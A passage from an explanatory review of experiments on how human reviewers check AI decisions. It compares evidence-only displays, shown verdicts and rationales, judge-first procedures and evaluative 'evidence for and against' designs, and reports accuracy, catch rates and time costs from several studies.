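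The rationale must also cover the facts that determine the right decision. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits and ask which has the shortest route. An AI that draws only the route to its chosen exit gives the reviewer almost no help, because the reviewer can confirm that the route is open but not that it is the shortest. They predict that drawing the shortest route to every exit would solve this problem. A hospital that asks an AI for the best of three treatments has the same problem, since a sound argument that one treatment works doesn't establish that it works better than the others.

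Whether a reviewer uses a rationale that meets these conditions depends on time and incentives. If the handler has 80 files to clear and nobody ever traces a wrong refusal back to the person who approved it, even a one-minute check may not seem worth the effort. A more accurate AI weakens the incentive further. If it is wrong on one case in 100 instead of one in five, each check is a twentieth as likely to find an error, though each remaining error may harm the customer just as much.

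For some decisions, no rationale can make the verdict verifiable. Fok and Weld give the example of two loan applications with identical details and the same AI prediction. One borrower repays and the other defaults, and the reviewer could not have determined from the files which one would default. By comparing a rationale with the file, the reviewer can still catch factual errors, such as an income the AI misread or a record that belongs to someone else.

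## Showing the evidence and withholding the verdict

An organization that doubts its AI's rationales can hide them, along with the verdict and the confidence score, and show reviewers only the evidence. For the canceled trip, the claims handler would see the two diagnoses from the hospital letter next to clause 4.2 and have to decide what follows from them. Researchers tested a version of this idea on aircraft displays long before language models existed.

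### Displays that report and displays that command

A *status display* reports a condition, such as ice on an aircraft's tail, while a *command display* recommends an action, such as retracting the flaps. In *Status or Recommendation* (1990), Crocoll and Coury gave people an imperfect aid for identifying aircraft. When the aid was wrong, people who had received its recommendation did worse than people who had received only status information.

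*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) tested the same distinction on pilots. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches on which ice formed, nine with no aid, nine with a status display and nine with a command display. The aid was a "smart icing system," which measures how ice changes the aircraft's performance and control (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002). Icing is a demanding test because ice on the wing and ice on the tail call for nearly opposite responses.

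Accurate information from either display helped the pilots. Inaccurate information made them do worse than pilots with no aid, and their performance dropped further with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable unless the aid is perfectly reliable. But an inaccurate status display still did harm, because it gave pilots false evidence about ice, and a pilot on approach has little time to check it.

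Users may not want the safer display. In an experiment on helicopter navigation, eight pilots used three displays: a basic one, one that suggested a route, and one that marked out the possible routes. In unusual situations, the pilots found the best solution in 6 of 16 cases with the suggested route and in 14 of 16 with the others. They still preferred the display that suggested a route, especially in the unusual situations.

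Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). As machines took over more of the work, people did better and had a lighter workload in normal operation, but did worse when the machine failed. The harm was most likely once automation moved from analyzing information to selecting actions. These experiments are only an analogy for document review, where people usually have longer to think and can look things up.

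Researchers have since extended this criticism of recommendations to AI. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang et al. (2024) argue that many systems designed to support pilots go straight to a recommendation and ignore the rest of the pilot's decision-making.

### Ten ways to help someone check a sentence

The most thorough test of an evidence-only display is the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They recruited online workers with no special training in fact-checking and divided them into ten groups, averaging 72 people each. Everyone judged sentences written by Gemini and could search the web. One group had no AI assistance. The other nine each saw a different selection of the fact-checking assistant's output, with warnings that it could mislead them.

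The main results cover 280 sentences on which the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower. The assistant was right on only 60.5% of them, so they were a hard test for any display that revealed the assistant's verdict.

| What reviewers saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No significant change | No significant change |
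| Search results and cited evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% (no significant change) |
| Evidence and rationale, with or without a confidence score (two groups) | Higher | Lower, but not significantly |
| Verdict | Higher | Lower, but not significantly |
| Verdict and confidence score | Higher | Significantly lower, about 53% (derived) |
| Evidence, rationale and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower, about 45% (derived) |
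| Evidence, rationale, verdict and confidence score | 84% | Significantly lower, about 46% (derived) |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

The derived figures are estimates. Reviewers who saw the evidence, rationale and verdict were right on 69.8% of all 280 sentences. They were right on 86% of the 60.5% that the AI judged correctly, so they must have been right on about 45% of the rest. The other two estimates come from the study's regression. For example, the coefficient for the verdict with a confidence score is −0.356, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by *e*<sup>−0.356</sup>, or 0.70, and so lowers accuracy from 61.5% to about 53%.

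The evidence-only display was the only one that helped reviewers when the AI was right without measurably hurting them when it was wrong. The AI misjudged about 110 of the 280 sentences. At these rates, a typical unassisted reviewer would catch 68 of those errors, one shown only the evidence would catch 71, and one shown the evidence, rationale and verdict would catch 50. The main benefit of withholding the verdict was therefore that reviewers still caught about as many errors as they would have unassisted.

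Overall, reviewers with the evidence were right 73.3% of the time. The paper gives two figures for unassisted reviewers, 69.3% in a chart and 67.3% in its appendix. The lower figure fits the results in the table (0.605 × 71.3 + 0.395 × 61.5 = 67.4), so the gain was 6.0 percentage points.

Search results without selected quotations brought accuracy to only 68.7%. This suggests that the AI helped by selecting the relevant passages, although the difference between 68.7% and 73.3% was not statistically significant.

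### How firm the result is

The harm from showing the verdict with a rationale is better established than the benefit of showing only the evidence. The drop in the catch rate had a p-value below 0.001, meaning that a drop at least that large would have less than a 0.1% chance of occurring if the rationale and verdict had no effect. The overall gain from evidence had a p-value of 0.023. This is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but Jain and colleagues compared nine displays with the same unassisted group, and a strict correction for nine comparisons would lower the threshold to about 0.006. In total accuracy, the evidence-only display significantly outperformed only two other displays, the verdict with a confidence score and the opposing outputs.

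The results for the verdict alone and for the rationale without a verdict are inconclusive. Reviewers did worse with these displays when the AI was wrong, and the p-value for at least one of them was just above the significance threshold. A study with larger groups might have found over-reliance with these displays too.

Paying reviewers for accuracy did not solve the problem. In a parallel experiment, reviewers could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. This bonus raised unassisted reviewers' catch rate from 61.4% to 67.1%, but reviewers who saw the evidence, rationale and verdict still did significantly worse than unassisted reviewers on the AI's errors. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments, by contrast, a larger bonus did reduce over-reliance. Tracing a route through a maze reveals any wall it crosses, but rereading a persuasive argument about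 a sentence may only make a reviewer more convinced.

The bonus also weakened the case for the evidence-only display. Among reviewers who could earn the bonus, those shown only the evidence were right 72.4% of the time and those without assistance 68.9%, a difference that was not significant.

### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

Jain and colleagues looked at the 280 low-confidence sentences separately because they wanted to divide the work between people and the AI. Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual unassisted reviewers were right 75.1% of the time, so asking people to review everything would have added errors. Instead, the researchers accepted the AI's verdict whenever its confidence was above 62% and gave the remaining 280 sentences to people, whose answers they combined by majority vote.

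The AI was right on about 92.4% of the 1,638 sentences it kept, a figure that follows from its accuracy on the whole collection and on the 280. The accuracy of the combined system is then

$$\frac{1638 \times 92.4\% + 280 \times \text{accuracy of the human vote}}{1918}$$

The vote of unassisted reviewers was right on 71.3% of the 280 sentences, for an overall accuracy of 89.3%. (The same figure appears in the table above by coincidence.) When reviewers saw the evidence, their vote was right on 84.5%, and overall accuracy was 91.3%, significantly better than both the AI alone and the system with unassisted reviewers.

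Part of that gain came from combining several people's answers. Individual reviewers in the 91.3% experiment were right on 75.1% of the 280 sentences, and combining their answers raised this to 84.5%. An organization with only one reviewer per case would gain much less. The researchers also let people who had taken part in the earlier experiments join this one, and acknowledge that practice may have raised the scores. They chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result, so it may work less well on new sentences.

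This division of work removed most of the cases in which trusting the AI would have helped, which also partly explains why the evidence-only display performed best. On sentences where the AI was more confident, some of the other displays led to higher accuracy than evidence alone. Sorting cases by confidence works only if the AI is more likely to be wrong when its confidence is low, as it was here.

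### Practiced reviewers

Cited evidence no longer gave reviewers a significant benefit on the 280 low-confidence sentences when Jain and colleagues ran a third round with the same pool of workers. By then, unassisted reviewers were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round, and on 74.1% of the low-confidence ones, up from 67.3% in the second. Reviewers who saw the evidence, rationale, verdict and confidence score were right on only 70.0% of the low-confidence sentences, significantly less than unassisted reviewers.

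The accuracy of the combined system shows the same change.

| Who judged the low-confidence sentences in the third round (majority vote) | Accuracy on all sentences |
|---|---|
| Unassisted reviewers | 90.3% |
| Reviewers with evidence | 90.5% |
| Reviewers with evidence, rationale and verdict | 89.3% |
| Reviewers with all of these and a confidence score | 88.9% |

Even the last of these beat the AI's 87.7%, so giving people the doubtful cases was still worthwhile. But by this stage the AI's help did not measurably improve their performance, and people did worse when they saw its full output.

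Practiced reviewers may have become good enough at searching to find the same passages themselves. Or the less capable workers may have stopped taking part, which would raise the average without anyone improving. Some of the workers had practiced on other fact-checking projects, so the study doesn't show how much experience it takes for the benefit to disappear. Whichever explanation is right, an organization that tests a display on new staff should test it again a few months later.

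Reviewers could also improve more with practice when they see only the evidence, a benefit that a short experiment would miss. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, studied whether people learn from a simulated AI while making nutrition decisions. Participants who saw a recommendation and an explanation made better decisions than people without help, but learned nothing. The same happened when participants chose first and saw the AI's advice afterward. When they saw an explanation without a recommendation and had to reach their own conclusion, they made better decisions and also learned.

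Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people learned because they had to think about the explanation to use it. If that holds for professional reviewers, withholding the verdict might gradually make them better at finding errors, while showing it might not. Jain and colleagues did not test this, because their workers could move between displays in the third round.

### Passages or explanations

Irons and colleagues had people check facts that an AI had extracted from articles. Those who saw an AI-written explanation caught about half as many errors as those who saw three retrieved paragraphs. The paragraphs also had a drawback, which appears in the results for the AI's right answers. The two middle columns in the table are calculated from the published averages, assuming that exactly 70% of the answers were right.

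| What reviewers saw beside the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected (catch rate) | Average time per correct judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written explanation | 98% | 41% | 25.4 seconds |
| Three paragraphs from the article | 84% | 81% | 33.0 seconds |
| Full article | 91% | 74% | 45.8 seconds |

The paragraphs led people to reject about one in six correct answers. Reviewers with the full article rejected fewer correct answers but also caught slightly fewer errors.

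Reviewers who saw the explanations trusted them no more than other reviewers trusted the paragraphs or the article. But they trusted the AI that had produced the answers more, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.3 in the paragraph group and 4.1 in the article group. An explanation may therefore make a system look more reliable even to people who don't find the explanation especially trustworthy.

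The experiment probably made explanations look less useful than they would be in a well-designed product. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, so participants who believed this had good reason to treat the explanation as an independent check. The researchers had actually instructed that AI to justify the answer, though it sometimes objected anyway. An AI instructed to look for errors would presumably have found more of them.

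The study also tested something slightly different from an evidence-only display. All the reviewers could see the AI's answer they were checking, but the paragraph group did not see a second AI's opinion of it. The explanation group had no access to the source text, so its low catch rate could come from the presence of an argument, the absence of evidence, or both.

### An earlier comparison that separates the two causes

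In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave 80 online workers claims that other people had written to be hard to verify from Wikipedia. Half of the claims were false. Some workers saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs, some saw an explanation by ChatGPT that included its verdict, and some saw both. The version of ChatGPT was GPT-3.5, now several generations old, and it was right on 78% of the claims.

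| What people saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Both | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

People who saw only the claim were right on 61% of the claims ChatGPT got right and 49% of those it got wrong. Total accuracy was 59% without help, 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with the explanation. Someone who considered only total accuracy and time would choose the explanation, because people who used it were about as accurate as those who used the paragraphs and took less than half the time.

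Adding an explanation to the paragraphs lowered the catch rate from 54% to 43%, and adding the paragraphs to an explanation raised it from 35% to 43%. This suggests that both causes contribute, and that having the evidence only partly protects people from a convincing wrong argument. But with 16 people in each group, these differences could be due to chance. The larger experiment by Jain and colleagues supports the first effect. Reviewers saw the same kind of evidence on both screens, and their catch rate was 64% with the evidence alone and about 45% when the rationale and verdict were added.

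The written comments collected by Si and colleagues help show how people recognize a wrong explanation. Among people who saw only the explanation and still answered correctly, the most common reason, at 41%, was that ChatGPT had contradicted itself. One explanation, for example, called a claim false and then listed facts that confirmed it. Among people who also saw the paragraphs, 64% of such comments cited something in the paragraphs. Without that evidence, catching an error depended largely on the AI visibly contradicting itself. Newer models probably do this less often, which would leave reviewers who see only an explanation with fewer clues.

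### An experiment in which explanations did no measurable harm

Warren and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion about explanations. Every participant saw the AI's verdict, the documents in closed boxes, and a percentage for how certain the AI was. One group saw nothing else, another also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another also saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. Both kinds of explanation quoted the documents.

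| What participants saw besides the verdict, the certainty and the documents | Used the AI's verdict when it was right | Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | Opened both documents for every claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The differences in how often people used the AI's verdict were not statistically significant. Explanations led people to open fewer documents, but this did not measurably increase over-reliance. Warren and colleagues suggest that an explanation built from quotations makes it easier for people to notice when the AI has misread its evidence. One participant wrote that they found "errors in the AI's logic" by reading the explanations.

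This result contradicts the others less than it seems to. Every participant saw the verdict and its certainty, so the experiment compared recommendations with and without an explanation. No group saw the evidence alone or worked unassisted. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, the verdict and confidence score were enough to cause over-reliance without a rationale. All three groups in the table may therefore have over-relied on the AI to a similar degree.

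The task also differed, in that participants chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research instead of judging whether a claim was true or false. Early trials had used the true-or-false question, but people concentrated on the documents and paid little attention to the AI. The new question made them evaluate the AI. It also gave them a safe answer when they were unsure, since someone who chose more research every time would never follow a wrong verdict. A claims handler who must pay or refuse by the end of the day cannot keep choosing more research.

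Other features of the experiment encouraged checking. The AI was wrong on four of the eight claims, so careful readers would soon have had reason to doubt it. Participants also had up to five minutes per claim. The study had enough participants to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a smaller one. The finding gives some support to showing the evidence next to a rationale that quotes it, in jobs where reviewers can postpone a decision.

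### Errors caught and right verdicts lost

Withholding the verdict makes reviewers less likely to agree with the AI when it is right. This happened in all three experiments that compared showing evidence with showing the AI's conclusion and rationale.

| Experiment | Correct where the AI was right: evidence / conclusion and rationale | Correct where the AI was wrong: evidence / conclusion and rationale |
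|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 79% / 86% | 64% / about 45% (derived) |
| Si and colleagues | 79% / 87% | 54% / 35% |
| Irons and colleagues | about 84% / 98% (derived) | about 81% / 41% (derived) |

Evidence raised the catch rate by 19, 19 and 40 percentage points respectively, and lowered accuracy on the AI's right answers by 7, 8 and 14 points. Which display leads to more correct decisions depends on how often the AI is right. Let *p* be that share. Evidence gives the higher total when

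$$(1-p) \times \text{gain where the AI is wrong} > p \times \text{loss where the AI is right}$$

The two sides are equal when *p* is about 0.74 for the results of Jain and colleagues and of Irons and colleagues, and about 0.70 for those of Si and colleagues. If the reviewers' rates stayed the same, showing the AI's conclusion would produce more correct decisions once the AI was right in more than about three cases in four. Many AI systems now exceed that accuracy on routine work.

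The calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally serious, but often they are not. If missing one of the AI's errors does five times as much damage as overruling it when it is right, the left side of the inequality becomes five times as large, and the balance for Jain and colleagues' results moves from 74% to about 93%. An insurer could estimate its own ratio by comparing the cost of wrongly refusing a customer with the cost of reopening a sound decision.

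The agreement between the three experiments may be partly luck, because they used different tasks, models and instructions.

### The time it takes to reach a conclusion

Reading evidence usually takes longer than reading an answer. Jain and colleagues found that reviewers took longer with every form of assistance than they did alone, and longest with search results that had no selected quotations. Evidence also added a lot of time, perhaps because people followed the links.

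Based on figures from Si and colleagues, the AI would be wrong on about 22 of 100 claims. Reviewers with the paragraphs would catch about 12 of those errors, and reviewers with the explanation about 8. Catching the 4 extra errors would take about two and a half more hours, or nearly 40 minutes per error, and the reviewers with paragraphs would also lose about 6 correct answers on the other 78 claims. That tradeoff could be worthwhile for cancer diagnoses but would not be for trivia.

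Showing evidence looks better when the alternative is showing the whole source, since reviewers in Irons and colleagues' study worked faster with paragraphs than with the full article. However, the researchers discarded responses from people who had not opened the material they were given, so the results don't cover reviewers who ignore the evidence, as some in an office will.

### When a few passages are not enough

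Short passages work less well when the answer draws on a whole document. Irons and colleagues separated simple answers, such as where a study took place, from answers that combined several points, such as a list of threats to an animal. For simple answers, people were similarly accurate with the full article, paragraphs, or an explanation. For combined answers, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with an explanation. They were also more accurate than people with paragraphs, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

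People given only paragraphs also accepted fewer of the combined answers than people given the full article. The researchers speculate that reviewers preferred to reject an answer they could not fully confirm. If the AI lists three threats and the paragraphs mention two, a cautious reviewer may mark the answer wrong even though the third appears elsewhere in the article. This under-reliance comes from missing evidence, and a link to the full document could reduce it.

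In Si and colleagues' experiment, the ten paragraphs contained everything needed to settle the claim in 81.5% of cases. ChatGPT was right on 80.4% of those claims and 67.6% of the rest, and people were also less accurate when evidence was missing. An evidence-only display is therefore least useful when the search has failed, which is also when the AI is more likely to be wrong. People did not seem to recognize this risk, since those who saw paragraphs were more confident than those who saw only an explanation, whether they were right or wrong.

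### Evidence that gives away the answer

A reviewer can sometimes infer a hidden verdict from the evidence the AI selects. If the AI displays only the archive's line dating the Alder Street bridge to 1934, the reviewer will guess that it judged "1932" to be wrong. A claims handler shown a clause about excluded illnesses next to a record of an inhaler will guess that the AI's verdict is to refuse the claim. The selection can influence a reviewer almost as strongly as a stated verdict, though less openly.

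In Jain and colleagues' experiment, the quotations came from an output that had reached the same verdict as the AI. If reviewers had simply inferred that verdict and followed it, their catch rate should have fallen, but it did not. However, the assistant also looked for opposing evidence, so an AI that collects only supporting passages might have a different effect. Warren and colleagues warn that selective quotation could be highly persuasive, particularly when documents are longer or more complex than the ones they used.

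An organization can measure how much the AI's evidence reveals about its verdict by showing the evidence to people who have not seen the verdict and asking them to guess it. If people guess the verdict nearly every time and agree with it in cases where the AI was wrong, the display is passing on the AI's mistakes.

Reviewers can also learn the verdict in other ways. An insurer might remove "refuse" from the screen but still sort its files into separate queues for likely refusals and likely payments. The handler would then know the AI's conclusion before opening the file.

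## Asking the reviewer to judge first or to weigh several answers

If an organization hides the AI's verdicts, reviewers lose the many that are right. It can instead keep the verdicts and change how it presents them. The claims handler might have to enter "pay," "refuse" or "ask for more information" about the canceled trip before the AI's "refuse" appears. Or the screen might show the case for paying beside the case for refusing and let the handler choose.

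### Making people think before they see the answer

Hospitals use checklists and compulsory pauses to interrupt snap diagnoses. Psychologists call such devices *cognitive forcing functions*. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them on decisions made with AI advice. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavor. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals.

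Some participants had no AI, and some saw its advice and explanation immediately. The rest faced one of three forcing steps: clicking a button to see the advice, making their own choice first and then deciding whether to change it, or waiting 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image.

| Share who picked the right ingredient | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Advice after a forcing step |
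|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals where the AI was right (derived) | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

The forcing steps more than tripled the catch rate but left it far below the 49% that people achieved without the AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people also used the AI's correct answers less. The three steps did not differ significantly, so the experiment provides no evidence that deciding first works better than just waiting.

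Participants rated the system as more complex when it included a forcing step (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64 without one). They also gave it slightly lower scores for trust and wanting to use it often, but those differences could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the versions they trusted and liked least.

Buçinca and colleagues also measured *need for cognition*, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and concluded that forcing mostly benefits people who score high on it. This is true of the complete task, which included choosing a replacement ingredient. On meals the AI got wrong, forcing raised high scorers' success from 2% to 11%, while low scorers' rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. But the benefit for catching the AI's error was fairly even, with success at spotting the right ingredient rising from 8% to 29% among high scorers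 and from 9% to 26% among low scorers. Only the high scorers trusted and liked the system significantly less with forcing.

### Whether the radiologist or the AI should go first

Professionals may react differently from online workers, because they have habits and a reputation to defend. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses before seeing the output, and could then revise them. The AI gave a percentage for each finding and put a red triangle beside any that reached 60%.

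That cutoff can be used to measure how much the triangle influences radiologists. A finding scored at 62% should look much like one scored at 57%, but only the 62% finding gets a triangle. Radiologists who saw the AI first reported 20% of the findings just below the cutoff and 48% of those just above it. Those who judged first reported 25% and 40%. The judge-first group changed so few diagnoses afterward that most of its 15-point rise probably reflects real differences between the findings. If so, the triangle's effect on the AI-first group was closer to 13 points than 28.

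Seeing the AI's findings first had little influence on radiologists when an error could kill the animal. Those who saw the AI's findings first reported 67% of the critical findings it had flagged, compared with 65% for those who judged first. For flagged findings that were not critical, the AI-first group reported 76% and the judge-first group 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people work harder on the diagnoses that matter most.

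Radiologists who judged first rarely changed their diagnoses after seeing the AI's. They revised 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, or about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. On findings where experts usually agree about the right answer, the judge-first group was right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the AI-first group. When the AI was right, the judge-first group was right 94% of the time, compared with 96% for the AI-first group. Overall accuracy was 90% for the judge-first group, 91% for the AI-first group and 94% for the AI alone. The study had too few radiologists to detect small differences in accuracy.

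Judging first added no measurable time. Both groups averaged just over three minutes per image, though individual speeds varied widely. But radiologists who had judged first found the AI less useful, and when they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. A hospital that wants such disagreements to lead to a second opinion would have to require one.

### Advice on request, or only after a disagreement

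A system can also show its verdict only in some cases. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, had people decide whether two photographs showed the same person, as a border officer does with a passport. The AI was right on 92.5% of the pairs.

In one experiment, 80 people judged some pairs with the AI's verdict on the screen and others with the verdict available at the press of a key. They asked for it on 26.5% of the pairs where they had the choice, and were more likely to follow it when they did. People tend to ask when they are unsure, so choosing when to see the verdict did not protect them from the AI's mistakes. When they did not ask, they did better on pairs the AI got wrong and worse on pairs it got right. Overall, their accuracy did not differ significantly from when the verdict was always on the screen.

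In another experiment, asking for more detail had the opposite effect. The 77 participants always saw the verdict and could sometimes choose to see a score for how similar the faces were. They asked for the score on 19.9% of the pairs where the verdict was wrong and 12.0% where it was right, and afterward they followed the verdict less often. Kokje and colleagues think people asked because they already doubted the AI. Their doubts were only slightly informative, since the AI was wrong on about 12% of the pairs where they asked, compared with 7.5% overall. People who asked were less accurate when the verdict was right and not significantly more accurate when it was wrong.

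In the last experiment, 86 participants first gave their own answer for some pairs. The AI's verdict appeared only if it differed from theirs, and they could then change their answer. The table is calculated from the published shares of each kind of decision.

| | Correct where the AI was right | Correct where the AI was wrong | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers, before any advice | 89.4% | 74.4% | 88.3% |
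| Verdict shown from the start | 94.0% | 71.7% | 92.3% |
| Verdict shown only after a disagreement | 95.7% | 62.4% | 93.2% |

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed and selective advice can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. Here that holds only for the pairs on which participants saw the advice. Across all the pairs, showing advice after a disagreement led to the lowest catch rate and the best use of the AI's right answers. The three total scores do not show this, and the difference in total score between the two ways of showing advice was not significant.

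The low catch rate follows from the design. When a question has two possible answers and the AI is wrong, a reviewer who starts out wrong has given the same answer as the AI, so no warning appears. A reviewer who starts out right sees the AI's wrong verdict and may give in. So this kind of advice cannot raise the catch rate above that of the first answers, and it helps only when the AI is right. The same is true if the system always shows the verdict after the first answer, unless the reviewer also sees evidence that reveals the AI's mistake.

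The first answers may be more useful for finding errors than the revised ones. In every 1,000 pairs, participants would initially disagree with the AI on about 154, and the AI would be wrong on 56 of those. An organization could send the 154 to a second person without showing either reviewer the AI's answer. That person would see 56 of the AI's 75 errors, along with 98 cases in which the AI had been right. This would require a second review of about 15% of cases and would miss the 19 errors that the AI shared with the first reviewer.

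### Sequential unmasking in forensic science

Forensic laboratories use a version of judging first called *sequential unmasking*. A fingerprint examiner records the features of a smudged print from a crime scene before seeing the suspect's print, because a clear print can make people see matching features in a blurred one. An expanded version, which Itiel Dror and Jeff Kukucka proposed in 2021, covers other expert judgments. A case manager gives the expert the most relevant information first and holds back anything likely to bias the judgment. An insurance reviewer would read the policy and the hospital letter before seeing the AI's verdict.

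*Bias is persistent* (Oberlader and Verschuere, 2025) tested the ordering on 308 people, most of them with no experience of assessing criminals. Participants read about a fictional man convicted of rape and scored him on a standard scale that uses age and criminal record. The researchers then told them that the correct score meant a below-average risk of reoffending. Some participants also read details that the scale ignores, such as the man's lack of empathy for the victim. They read these either before using the scale or after learning the result. Finally, all participants said whether their own assessment would match the scale's result.

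Of the people who never saw the extra details, 48% departed from the result, compared with 76% of those who read the details first and 72% of those who read them afterward. Almost all the departures were toward higher risk. The data were about 7.5 times more likely if the order made no difference than if reading the details later helped.

This evidence weakens, with the ratio falling to 2.75, when the analysis leaves out the quarter of participants who filled in the scale incorrectly. The study also can't show that the departures were mistakes, because the man was fictional and has no true risk. And it tested only the ordering, while the full procedure has other safeguards, such as explicitly considering alternative explanations.

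The result still shows a weakness in any design that delays information without excluding it from the decision. Participants used the scale without knowing about the man's attitude, but they knew about it when they made their final assessment. A claims handler is in the same position if they write "ask for more information," see the AI's verdict of "refuse" and can then change their answer. The first answer at least stays on file, so a supervisor can see which decisions changed after the AI's verdict appeared.

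### Evidence for and against every answer

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, objects that even a delayed explanation supports only the AI's own answer, so a reviewer who favors a different answer gets no help in testing it. Miller proposes *evaluative AI*, which presents the evidence for and against each plausible answer, or *hypothesis*, without necessarily recommending one.

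Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that distinguishes seven conditions. It highlights the three most likely without ranking them, and the doctor chooses which to explore. For basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the tool might list the lesion's location, color, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence in favor. The lesion's asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of color would be evidence against it.

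The argument rests partly on how good decision-makers work. Miller cites a 2003 study of trainee anesthesiologists in which those who fixed on one diagnosis did poorly and those who kept an open mind did little better. The best trainees jumped to a diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it. A tool that lists only the evidence for its own answer doesn't help with that search.

Miller recommends the approach for important, infrequent decisions by people who are accountable for them and have time to explore. Miller accepts that it will probably take more mental effort than a recommendation, and that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. If the tool wrongly leaves the true diagnosis off the shortlist, the doctor may not consider it, and nothing on the screen will show that it is missing.

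### Measuring how strongly evidence favors an answer

To fill in such a display, a system has to decide which answers each fact supports and how strongly. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used a measure called *weight of evidence*. For a hypothesis *h* and a fact *x*, it is

$$\text{woe}(h \mid x) = \log \frac{P(x \mid h)}{P(x \mid \text{not } h)}$$

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it. Suppose 60% of high-priced houses are very well built, compared with 15% of other houses. Learning that a house is very well built multiplies the odds that it is high-priced by 60/15, or 4, so the weight of this fact is log 4. If 20% of high-priced houses and 40% of the others have no fireplace, learning that a house has none halves the odds, so the weight is −log 2. The two weights add up to log 2, so together the facts double the odds.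 If a third of all houses are high-priced, the odds rise from 1:2 to 1:1, a 50% chance.

Adding the weights is valid only if the facts are independent once the price band is known. The model that Le and colleagues used relies on this independence. But new houses may also tend to be better built, in which case the sum would count some of the same evidence twice.

In one study, 302 people judged whether each of 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. The AI was wrong on half of the houses.

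| What participants saw | Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong | Gave a different answer when the AI was right | Average time for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer and the evidence about it | 73.9% | 17.8% | 17.9 minutes |
| The same evidence, without the AI's answer | 54.2% | 41.3% | 18.6 minutes |
| The evidence about all three answers | 53.3% | 24.4% | 18.1 minutes |

Showing the evidence about every answer cut over-reliance by about 21 percentage points and raised under-reliance by about 7, with no significant difference in time. Participants' confidence also matched their accuracy better than with the other displays. An evidence-only display can fail, as in the middle row, where participants saw pluses and minuses without knowing which price band they referred to, and many ignored them.

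The result depends partly on how often the AI was wrong. Participants who avoid the AI's wrong answer may still choose the other wrong price band. Even if they had always chosen the right one, the three-sided display would have produced fewer correct decisions than the recommendation with an AI that was right on more than about 76% of houses.

For one house, the evidence was misleading. All of it favored a medium price, and there was strong evidence against a high one. Everyone who saw the three-sided display chose medium, but the house had sold for a high price. The evidence for all three answers came from the same model that would otherwise have made the recommendation, so reviewers didn't have three independent sources, and an error in the model affected all three columns.

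### Later tests with less favorable results

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such benefit. Participants were given 20 facts about each of four people and estimated the probability that each person earned more than the median income. They could earn up to £6 for accurate estimates. The evaluative display hid the evidence behind two buttons, one for points in favor and one for points against. It did not significantly improve participants' estimates, and they engaged with the evidence only superficially.

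Several differences could explain the conflict. Participants judging house prices had six facts to consider, saw some evidence without asking for it, and practiced on three examples. They also worked with an AI that was wrong half the time, so almost any display that made them agree with it less would have seemed to help.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for effects that accuracy doesn't capture. They showed 290 people puzzles of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. The AI was right 70% of the time. Some participants received its recommendation, some explored evidence and uncertainty without a recommendation, and some had no AI help. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants who explored the evidence averaged 48.5 seconds per decision, against 28.9 for those who saw only the recommendation.

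The researchers then separated people's ability to tell themes from non-themes from their willingness to say that a theme was present. If *H* is the share of real themes a person accepts, *F* is the share of false themes the person accepts, and *Z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, then

$$\text{ability} = Z(H) - Z(F) \qquad \text{threshold} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H) + Z(F)]$$

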